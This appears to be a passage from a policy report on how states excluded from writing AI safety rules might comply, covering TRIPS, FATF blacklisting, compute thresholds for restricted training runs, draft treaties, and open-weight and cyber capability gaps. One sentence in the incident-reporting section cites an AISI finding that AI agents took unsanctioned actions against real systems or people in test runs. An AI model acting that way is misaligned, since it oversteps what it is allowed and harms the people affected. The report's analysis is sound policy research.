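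Drug companies saw Section 3(d) as a way to evade the treaty. Watal defends it, arguing that TRIPS does not define "invention" or "inventive step", so each country may set its own test. No government has challenged the provision before a WTO panel in two decades. That is some evidence that governments expected to lose, though they may have preferred to press India in private. South Centre's *UK–India CETA Patents and International Intellectual Property Governance* (2026) finds that the patent provisions in India's trade deal with Britain stay largely at the level of TRIPS, so at least one rich partner has not obtained much more.

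### Medicines and the reopened bargain

In 1997 South Africa passed a law that let its health minister import patented medicines from countries where they were cheaper. About forty drug companies sued to stop it, and the US government at first supported them. Millions of South Africans had HIV, and the drugs that could keep them alive cost far more than most could pay. The companies dropped the case in April 2001 after protests in many countries. The India Forum (2026) argues that they had also wanted to deter other developing countries from using the flexibilities in TRIPS.

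African governments, which had contributed little to the original text, now led developing countries in seeking a declaration on medicines, and Brazil played a crucial role. After the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, the United States threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic, which made it awkward for American officials to tell other countries that they could not do the same. The Doha Declaration, which WTO members adopted that November, confirmed that each government may issue compulsory licences and choose its grounds for doing so. In Watal's view, this only restated what TRIPS already allowed. Even so, if an American official objected to a licence, a health minister could now cite a text that the United States had approved.

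The declaration postponed the harder problem of helping countries with no drug industry. A compulsory licence is of little use to them because TRIPS limits it mainly to supplying the home market. In 2003 WTO members agreed on a procedure for licensing exports to such countries, but governments have completed it only once. Rwanda asked for an AIDS medicine in July 2007, Canada licensed the company Apotex that September, and the first shipment left a year later. Bolivia tried to buy a COVID-19 vaccine from Canada through the same procedure in 2021, but Canada never issued the licence.

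Critics blame the procedure, which requires two governments to act for each product and quantity. Its defenders reply that few countries needed it, because India was already exporting cheap copies of older medicines and the threat of a licence can bring a price down. Both explanations are plausible for AIDS drugs, but the second does not fit COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, when poor countries could not buy enough at any price.

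India and South Africa asked the WTO in October 2020 to suspend patents, trade secrets and some other rights for products used against COVID-19. More than a hundred countries came to support the idea. The European Union, Switzerland and Britain opposed it, arguing that a lack of factories and know-how limited supply more than intellectual property rights did. The United States supported a waiver for vaccines only. The WTO's decision came in June 2022, after most of the rich world had its vaccines, and was much narrower than the request. For five years, it let eligible developing countries license vaccine patents and export more of what they made, but it didn't require anyone to share trade secrets. Members never agreed to extend it to tests and treatments, and no country is known to have used it. Developing countries had won less each time they tried to renegotiate TRIPS, and they won less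 again with this decision.

### Poor states with stricter laws than TRIPS required

Many of the poorest states did not use all the freedom they had under TRIPS. Deere compared how the WTO's developing members carried out the treaty from 1995 to 2007. Almost half of the 73 countries with a deadline in January 2000 missed it. Yet almost half of the thirty least developed countries that were founding members passed laws well before their own deadline. Over a third of the developing members, including Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, had many "TRIPS-plus" provisions, meaning protection beyond what the treaty requires. *Disparities Seen In Developing Countries’ TRIPS Implementation* (Saez, 2007) reports that Deere found no clear correlation between a country's income and the strength of its laws.

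The surprising strictness of the poorest states is largely the result of one regional decision. Deere's slides on *The Implementation Game* put 32 countries in the TRIPS-plus group, including 14 least developed countries. (Her book says that over half of the group were least developed, so the two counts do not quite agree.) Twelve of the 14 belong to the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, from its French initials), whose mostly French-speaking members share a single patent law. The other two, Cambodia and Nepal, negotiated terms to join the WTO years after it was founded.

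The OAPI countries did not face the trade threats that India and Brazil did. They had few patent specialists, so ministries deferred to their patent offices, which relied on training and advice from WIPO and other donors. At a seminar that Saez covered, Boumediene Mahi, an Algerian diplomat who coordinated the African states at WIPO, said that WIPO's assistance had begun to mention the flexibilities only in the previous two years. He added that regional offices sometimes made decisions that member countries applied without being able to discuss them at home. Christoph Spennemann, a UN legal expert, said that some West African producers expected strong patents to attract foreign investment. They may have sincerely wanted the stricter law, but they had mostly heard the arguments for it.

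Trade pressure worked differently in richer developing countries. Deere's slides show American pressure under Section 301 on ten countries in the TRIPS-plus group, including Chile, Jordan and Morocco. They also show it on Brazil, India, Thailand and South Africa, which made mixed use of the flexibilities. The ten TRIPS-plus countries had each signed a free trade agreement with the United States, but none of the nine countries listed in the mixed group had. Threats alone therefore do not explain the stricter laws, and a trade deal that offered something in return seems to have mattered a great deal. Governments that already favored strong patents may also have been more willing to sign.

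Deere and Spennemann both observe that the countries most active in the original negotiations later made the most skilful use of the flexibilities in TRIPS. This is some of the better evidence that taking part in negotiations affects what happens after a treaty is signed. The effect is hard to isolate, though, because India and Brazil also had large drug industries and capable ministries, which would have helped them anyway.

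Strict laws often had little effect. Some African patent offices granted patents on things that their own laws excluded, and by the end of 2007 fewer than fifteen governments had issued a compulsory licence, although most developing countries' laws allowed it. Trade in counterfeits grew at the same time. Hold and Mercurio, in *Transitioning to Intellectual Property*, conclude that most least developed countries had made no significant progress in implementing TRIPS. This conclusion and Deere's finding about early laws can both be right. Her slides also list 15 least developed countries with weak laws or none, among them Angola, Bangladesh and Haiti, and countries that had passed laws still needed examiners, judges and customs officers to apply them.

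### The promise of technology transfer

The poorest states received one promise in return. During the negotiations, Bangladesh, speaking for the least developed countries, demanded that any agreement ensure the effective transfer of technology to them (South Centre, 2025). Under Article 66.2, developed members "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to promote such transfer.

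The article's wording falls well short of the demand. A government meets its duty by offering an incentive, whether or not any technology is transferred. The article specifies no sum, type of technology or date. Private companies also own most of the technology, and a government can encourage them to share it but cannot easily order them to.

Suerie Moon studied developed countries' reports to the TRIPS council about their efforts from 1999 to 2007, and later updated the work. Moon (2011), in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs*, found little evidence that the article had produced significant incentives beyond business as usual. The countries wrote these reports themselves and had good reason to list everything they could, so the finding is fairly damaging. Technology may still have reached least-developed countries through trade, aid and investment. Watal and Caminero (2017), in *Least-developed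 countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement*, point out that governments disagree about what "transfer of technology" and "incentives" mean, and ask both sides to do more. The dispute was still unresolved when a doctoral thesis, *Reimagining the Technology Transfer Obligation in Article 66* (2023), asked whether the article was fit for purpose.

Offers of AI training and computing power, such as those made at Bridgetown, could fail in the same way. The ozone treaty's fund, by contrast, paid for agreed costs. A state considering a burdensome AI rule would be sensible to ask who will deliver what help, by when, and whether its own duties lapse if the help does not arrive.

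### The case that the regime held

Roberto Azevêdo, a Brazilian who then led the WTO, wrote in his foreword to Watal and Taubman's book that people no longer see TRIPS as a one-sided imposition, and that some middle-income countries have become major users of the patent system. As the WTO's head he was bound to take a favourable view, but he had considerable evidence for it. By the end of 2007 most developing members had extended patents to twenty years and to all fields of technology. No country has left the WTO over TRIPS. China, which stood to lose billions by the World Bank's estimate, now has many patents of its own to protect. Watal writes that even in India there has been relatively little outcry over medicine prices compared with the fears of the 1990s.

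On this view, the pressure worked and the disputes were only the normal business of applying a treaty. Patent law did spread, and it would probably have spread much more slowly without Section 301. But the pressure had far more influence over whether states had a patent law than over what that law did. The quiet in India is partly due to Section 3(d) and the other limits that its negotiators and Parliament secured. States also could not leave TRIPS without leaving the WTO. Membership was so valuable that governments had good reason to stay and look for the narrowest reading a panel would tolerate, or to reopen the terms when an epidemic gave them allies.

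### AI rules without trade sanctions

No AI safety agreement is backed by tariffs, so a government that dislikes an AI rule can decline to adopt it. India and Brazil could not refuse patent rules for long. An unpopular AI rule would therefore probably lead to more open refusals than TRIPS did, and fewer unenforced laws.

The leading AI states could create similar pressure by withholding chips or models from countries that refuse a rule, which would make TRIPS a closer guide. Some governments would copy a template law that they had no staff to apply, and those with an AI industry would look for exceptions. Patent law can tolerate such uneven implementation. When India refused Novartis a patent, the company lost sales mainly in one country, and anyone could read the judgment. If a government interpreted a safety rule so narrowly that a dangerous open-weight model was released, people everywhere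 could download it. Delay would also do more harm. A ten-year transition was tolerable for medicines, but frontier models can be out of date within a year.

Governments would have less reason to evade an AI rule against helping people build biological weapons than they had to evade TRIPS, because TRIPS moved money from poorer countries to foreign companies, while the weapons rule protects every country that follows it. They would have more reason to evade the rule if it also kept useful models from them, which Pakistan's foreign minister warned about at the UN.

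The OAPI countries' experience is also relevant to AI training offered by China, the United States or the UN. A ministry with two AI specialists will probably write the law its trainers recommend. If the trainers explain only what a rule requires, and not what it leaves a country free to decide, the ministry may again adopt a law that is stricter than it needs and that it cannot carry out.

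## What an AI safety agreement would need from states that did not write it

Developing states that accepted TRIPS often passed the required laws without applying them. Scholars disagree about why states fall short of their international obligations. One side would offer excluded states money and experts to help them comply with an AI agreement, while the other would threaten them with losses if they did not.

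### Two explanations of compliance

The managerial explanation of compliance, set out in *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), assumes that governments generally try to keep the agreements they sign. Officials have little time to recalculate the value of every obligation, so they follow a rule once it exists. They also feel bound by law, and they have usually shaped the agreement to suit their country's interests. When a state falls short, the usual causes are an unclear text, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes outside its control. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing.

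Chayes and Chayes describe ministries arguing over a draft treaty, sometimes for years, and working out what they want as they do so. They also cite the trade lawyer Robert Hudec's observation that GATT's early officials had drafted its rules and would have found it personally embarrassing to break them. A ministry that receives a finished text has been through none of this. Chayes and Chayes conclude that if violations are widespread, the agreement probably failed to reflect the interests of the states living under it. On this view, excluded states would comply less, and technical help would solve only part of the problem.

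Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that the generally good record of compliance is misleading because governments choose which agreements to make, and mostly choose ones that require little of them. An agreement's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In an invented example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. A 5 per cent cut will hold if each country expects two periods of punishment for cheating. The deepest cut that can hold, about 37 per cent, requires them to expect permanent punishment.

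According to this enforcement explanation, a state will obey a rule if the penalty for cheating exceeds what it would gain, and will cheat otherwise, whether or not it helped write the rule.

Neither explanation fits every case. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, the text was clear, governments had enough time, and states with more political capacity did not comply better, which counts against the managerial explanation. But penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, and they work best against weak states. TRIPS provides some support for both explanations, since India and Brazil changed their laws under trade threats, while many poorer states lacked the specialists to apply theirs.

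Existing AI rules provide too little evidence to settle the argument because so few of them are demanding. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, so weak rules are not limited to poorer countries.

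### Five duties and the states they depend on

An AI safety agreement would probably require states to track AI chips, report large data centres, secure model weights, report incidents and limit dangerous uses. The first three depend heavily on where the computing power is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) puts about three quarters of the capacity in its data set in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the data set covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The New York Times reported in 2025, citing Oxford University research, that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

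A few developing states outside the Network have large computing sites or are building them. They include India, Malaysia, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia (counting the Gulf states as part of the Global South by region). Most of the others have very little computing power.

**Tracking chips.** The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each state to register every group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Most of this work would fall to states that host large computing sites and to trading hubs that chips pass through. Malaysia is both, and since July 2025 it has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or tranship American AI chips. It introduced the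 rule while Washington was pressing it about smuggling to China, which fits the enforcement explanation. A country with few chips matters mainly if smugglers set up front companies there.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) suggests licensing operators with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips and making them report customers who train frontier models. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show who is renting it or what for. The host government can require the operator to disclose this, whereas foreign inspectors usually need that government's permission to enter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that national regulators and treaty inspectors need quite different things from controls built into chips. Cooperation from India or the UAE would therefore be hard to replace. Malawi could probably comply by stating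 that it has no such site.

An agreement would need states that host frontier models to help secure the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies may keep copies in several countries to serve customers there, so a state that never hosts a training run can still have a frontier model on its territory. The model's security then depends on local guards and staff, and on whether the host's intelligence service tries to take the weights. Inspectors would find it very hard to check what the intelligence service does, so developers would have to trust the host or keep their best models elsewhere. States with little computing power matter much less for securing weights, mainly when police need their help to catch a thief.

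The agreement would need these states to report incidents, which can happen far from any large data centre. Britain could discover some incidents in laboratory tests without other states' help. Schwab and colleagues note that its AISI recorded nineteen cases in ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But a new kind of AI-assisted fraud might show up first at a bank in Nairobi or Dhaka. The jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied mostly rely on reporting channels borrowed from other regulation. Those channels cannot combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, so a pattern across ten countries could go unnoticed.

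Penalties are a poor way to get states to report incidents. A government that fears punishment can report nothing, and other states may be unable to tell whether it had no incidents or hid them. Offering help seems more promising, especially to the many low-income countries that have no team for responding to computer security incidents.

**Limiting dangerous uses.** Anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can misuse a model from almost anywhere, so the duty to limit dangerous uses falls on police forces and laboratory regulators in nearly every state. Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Authorities therefore tend to act after harm has occurred, which may be acceptable for fraud but would be far too late for a pathogen.

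A small agreement that included the main host states could cover most of the world's large data centres, but most of the places where incidents and misuse may occur would be outside it.

### How many chips a forbidden training run needs

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place where the restriction does not apply. Suppose an agreement restricts training runs of 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps), and a company wants to carry one out in a country that has not joined. An H100 chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but a large training run may use only about 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so the company would need about 29,000 chips to finish the run in that time.

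These chips would cost about $900 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for sixteen H100s. Few governments outside the current institutions could buy that many, and fewer could do so secretly. But some sites could become large enough. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each does the work of about two and a half H100s. If one company installed its full allowance at a single site, the same run would take about 33 days.

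India's government had about 38,000 chips in its shared pool at the start of 2026, but they were of different types and belonged to several providers, so nobody could simply use them all for one training run. Brazil has Latin America's largest data-centre industry, but at the end of 2025 it had no publicly known cluster close to that size.

A case in Malaysia illustrates how leakage can work. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases of hard drives and trained models on about 300 rented servers. US rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but their company used such chips without importing them. If each server held eight H100s, the engineers had about 2,400 chips, which could complete about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. That is about a twelfth of 10²⁶ but well above the limit in some draft treaties.

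*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports proposed limits as low as 10²¹ operations, which a single H100 could reach in about a month. The table uses the same assumptions as the example above.

| Limit in operations | Law or proposal that uses it | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues; Scher and colleagues | 290 | $9 million |
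| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 2,900 | $90 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier AI law | 29,000 | $900 million |

A limit of 10²⁶ training operations would need the cooperation of few hosts, but it could miss many capable models. In 2025, Scher and colleagues noted that many models near the frontier had used only slightly more than 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had used about 4 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁴ would catch such models, but then any state with a few hundred chips could host a forbidden run. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given capability, by two-thirds each year according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years.

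To build a frontier model, a country with 290 chips would also need skilled researchers, data and a great deal of computing for experiments before the final run. The more likely danger is that an experienced laboratory rents a site abroad. For now, the United States can discourage this by threatening to deny chips to the host, whether or not the host belongs to any safety institution. That threat will weaken if China can sell the host enough good chips.

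### What blacklisting achieved against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is probably the best evidence that a small group can get the rest of the world to adopt its rules. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it issued forty recommendations against money laundering the following year. In 2000 and 2001 it blacklisted 23 non-member jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Indonesia, Nigeria and the Philippines. All 23 had changed enough to leave the list by October 2006. FATF still has only about forty members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

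The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty and can't fine a country. It publishes the names of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, and foreign banks then examine those countries' transactions more closely, charge more or stop dealing with them. This gives governments a reason to avoid being listed even if they don't consider FATF legitimate. Kida and Paetzold's IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) estimated that being placed on the milder "grey list" reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

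Anti-money-laundering laws have spread much further than effective enforcement. FATF's own 2022 review found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to act on them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than one per cent of laundered criminal money. Newer rules show a similar pattern. According to *Provable Compliance* (2026), FATF's July 2026 update on cryptocurrencies and similar assets reported more implementation but continuing gaps in operation and supervision.

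One experiment suggests that the pressure changed behaviour, at least in some places. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms in more than 180 countries to set up companies. FATF's standards require such firms to identify the customer, yet nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rule far more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries that wrote it. The havens had been excluded from writing the rule, and FATF had blacklisted several of them.

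FATF is therefore a serious counterexample to the claim that outsiders will not follow rules they did not write. It is a less clear example of lasting exclusion, because it admitted Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in 2000, South Africa in 2003, China in 2007 and India in 2010. Regional bodies also let smaller states help assess one another. Nobody knows how well blacklisting would have worked over 35 years without these changes.

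The UAE, now a major computing host, was on the grey list from March 2022 until February 2024. It increased investigations and prosecutions to get off the list. The European Parliament was unconvinced and in April 2024 opposed removing the UAE from the EU's own list. Gulf governments respond to this kind of pressure, though observers disagree about how much they change.

An AI blacklist could work similarly if the leading states controlled the supply of chips as firmly as large banks control international payments. They probably will not, since a country can run Chinese models on Chinese hardware but can hardly trade without foreign banks. Banks also apply FATF's pressure themselves because they fear fines, and no equivalent group of companies checks every country's AI transactions. Finally, rules against money laundering can do some good even if most of the dirty money gets through, but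 an AI rule that stopped most thefts of a dangerous model would still fail once a single copy was public.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

Trager and colleagues based their proposal for jurisdictional certification partly on FATF. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had suggested similar import limits a month earlier.

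Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but does not impose penalties itself. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States.

International agreements often go unenforced because each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that traded freely with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that this would be harder to negotiate and that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

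The proposal accounts for weak capacity as well as weak incentives. A state without its own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its territory, while keeping responsibility for punishing them. Trager and colleagues also want both frontier and other states on the board, perhaps with seats reserved for the most advanced, as at the International Atomic Energy Agency. This combination is more plausible than penalties alone, because a ministry without staff who know how to inspect a data centre can't do it even under threat of penalties.

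The trade restrictions would affect developing states unevenly. The UAE and Malaysia could lose the chips on which their data-centre industries depend, so they would have strong reasons to seek certification. Chad buys few chips and sells no AI, so the threat might matter little to it. But if importers applied the ban to any product designed or marketed with AI, it could hurt a poor country that exports clothing. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model a foreign company had used, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

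### The same duties in recent draft treaties

Some newer drafts have stricter controls and give most states less say. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. The council could invite other states to its discussions or admit them later. Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The United States and China would pay for the regular budget, which would remove a financial obstacle for poor states but make them more dependent on the two powers.

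The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² operations in one to three weeks, so an Indian university training a fairly small model could need permission from both the United States and China. India seems unlikely to accept this easily, given its insistence at the UN on choosing its own models.

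Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the danger. They propose benefits for states that join and, if necessary, economic sanctions on those that don't. They argue that a halt must cover every country because one superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal. FATF's record suggests that sanctions could get many states to sign, but it gives less reason to expect the almost perfect compliance this treaty needs. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after joining.

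Scholefield and colleagues would instead give an international network of AI safety institutes the power to pause development it considered too risky. If the existing ten-member Network took on this role without admitting more states, its narrow membership would become far more controversial.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, which inspect their members, also help them with peaceful uses of the technology. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, had no formal inspections, and a secret Soviet programme went undetected. This suggests that host states would need a good reason to let inspectors in under an AI agreement, and that their signatures would give little assurance without inspections.

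Even a few outsiders could threaten an agreement among the strongest states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement signed by China and the members of NATO. A country that did not sign, and had been far behind, then gets enough chips to train at the agreed limit. The signatories might want to withdraw to stay ahead, and they would have little time, since the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. Finke therefore recommends letting states withdraw on four months' notice. With such a clause, a single country that had enough chips and refused to join could lead the signatories to abandon limits they were otherwise willing to keep.

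## How AI capabilities reach excluded states

A government outside the safety institutions can download an advanced AI model that somebody else has trained, so it does not need 29,000 chips to have one. AI capabilities also reach the rest of the world from the leading laboratories by several other routes. Most of these routes spread the ability to use advanced AI much faster than the ability to build it, and safety institutions influence only a few of them.

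### Six routes

An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A ministry in Lusaka could download it over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Running it is harder, because the weights would fill thirteen H100 chips and the ministry would probably need sixteen to leave room for the model's working memory. Sixteen chips would cost about $500,000 to buy, or about $29,000 a month to rent at $2.50 per chip per hour.

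Smaller models need much less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). Some useful models are small enough to run on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

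Distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model thousands of questions and trains the weaker model on the answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make a small open model follow instructions, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The weaker model learns mainly what the questions cover, so it can be weak in other areas. A company that sells access to its model can block customers who seem to be distilling it, but nobody can stop people from distilling a model they have downloaded.

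States can also obtain the chips to train models themselves, or rent chips in another country, as the Chinese engineers did in Kuala Lumpur. Few developing states have bought many chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the share of the world's AI computing power received since 2022 by all countries other than the United States and China at about 18 per cent. Smuggled chips mostly go to Chinese buyers, who have the money and the engineers to use large numbers of them. Other excluded states may still benefit if a Chinese laboratory trains a model on smuggled chips and publishes the weights.

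Skilled people carry knowledge that published papers leave out, such as how to keep a long training run from failing. They mostly move to the leading laboratories, so excluded states gain that knowledge only when some of these people return or advise colleagues at home.

The last route is cheaper training, which lets a late starter reproduce an earlier result for a fraction of the original cost. The table lists who can restrict each route and what a safety institution could contribute.

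| Route | Who can restrict it | What a safety institution can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The developer or its government, before release | Test the model and recommend changes or a delay |
| Distillation | The company that sells access | Share ways to spot suspicious accounts |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies and the host government | Write standards for checking customers |
| Chip sales and smuggling | Exporting governments and customs officers | Advise on which chips matter |
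| Skilled migration | Immigration and export authorities | Very little |
| Cheaper training | Nobody, once the methods are public | Measure the trend and revise thresholds |

Today's institutes can do most by testing models before release, and excluded states may be able to do more of this than their lack of agreements with laboratories suggests. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026 but did not publish the weights until 4 November. An institute in Nairobi or Brasília could have bought access and tested the model in between, while Moonshot could still decide not to publish the weights. The institute would have needed specialists ready to start at once, and Moonshot would have had no duty to consider their findings.

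### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this by finding the day a closed model first matched the open model's score on a combined index of tests. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out.

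Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so three months probably understates the gap in everyday use. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026.

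Open models have been further behind in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) identified GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between the scores of closed models released in March and April. By October the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

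*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, found a similar delay with a different method. It compared models on 70 short tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step without human help. One range requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the ranges it matched those released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The ranges have no active defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a bank's well-defended network.

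Individual results can differ considerably. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that a British and American study in July gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 per cent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models. Yet AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, within months, K3's successor did about as well as a June frontier model on three new ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one.

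A delay of this length hardly matters to a tax office that wants to use AI to sort letters, and price may matter more. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. For a government with a small budget, this difference is a strong reason to choose the Chinese model, regardless of its view of the Network.

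### What cheaper training makes affordable

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on a training run, and better methods then reduce the cost of the same result sixfold each year. The cost would fall to about $16.7 million after one year and about $2.8 million after two, which is less than a third of the average AI safety institute's annual budget. Estimates of the rate vary a good deal. At the threefold rate used in the earlier chip calculation, the cost after two years would be about $11 million.

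Both figures cover only the final training run. The developer must also pay for data, staff, failed runs and experiments to find which methods work. Some of the savings may depend on techniques that laboratories keep secret, or may appear only in very large runs. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further, and a chip shortage would raise it. A government that trained such a model would still have to pay to run it for millions of citizens.

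The leading developers also advance during those two years. Progress that cuts the cost of repeating the old result to $2.8 million also lets the leader get 36 times as much from its next $100 million. Excluded states could therefore remain far behind in economic or military competition. But safety also depends on the absolute level of capability. A model that can help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers can still do so after better models appear, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

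### Access that Washington withdrew and restored

Governments and companies have begun to restrict who may use the strongest closed models, mainly because these models can be used in cyberattacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg's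 *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department had stretched export law, which had dealt with transfers of sensitive technology, to cover mere use of a model.

The department first relaxed the order for some "trusted" domestic organisations, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports, and lifted it at the end of June. Around the same time, it emerged that OpenAI had been asked to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to DW.

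The order did not distinguish between allies and developing states, or between members of the Network and everyone else, so membership in a testing network evidently does not guarantee access to models. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO received Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. The paper describes Europe's strongest cyber capability as something that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can take back.

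Allies got an early chance to ask for better terms at the G7 summit in France that month. Leaders there discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes the scheme as still under discussion when the summit ended. A developing state could in principle apply to become a partner, but seven rich countries would have designed the scheme.

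India is the clearest public case of a developing state that sought assurances. It raised the cut-off with American officials at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's technology ministry, said the officials had mentioned an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). This does not promise that the United States will provide the next model, and nothing suggests that it binds a future administration. India had this meeting only because it belonged to the supply-chain group, and most African governments had no such meeting.

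### What denial means for defenders

A security team with access to a closed model can search its own systems for weaknesses before criminals can download an open model with similar capabilities. An organisation that regained access to Mythos 5 on 1 July had about four months to do this before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. A team in a country without access had no time to prepare, because it received the open model on the same day as the attackers.

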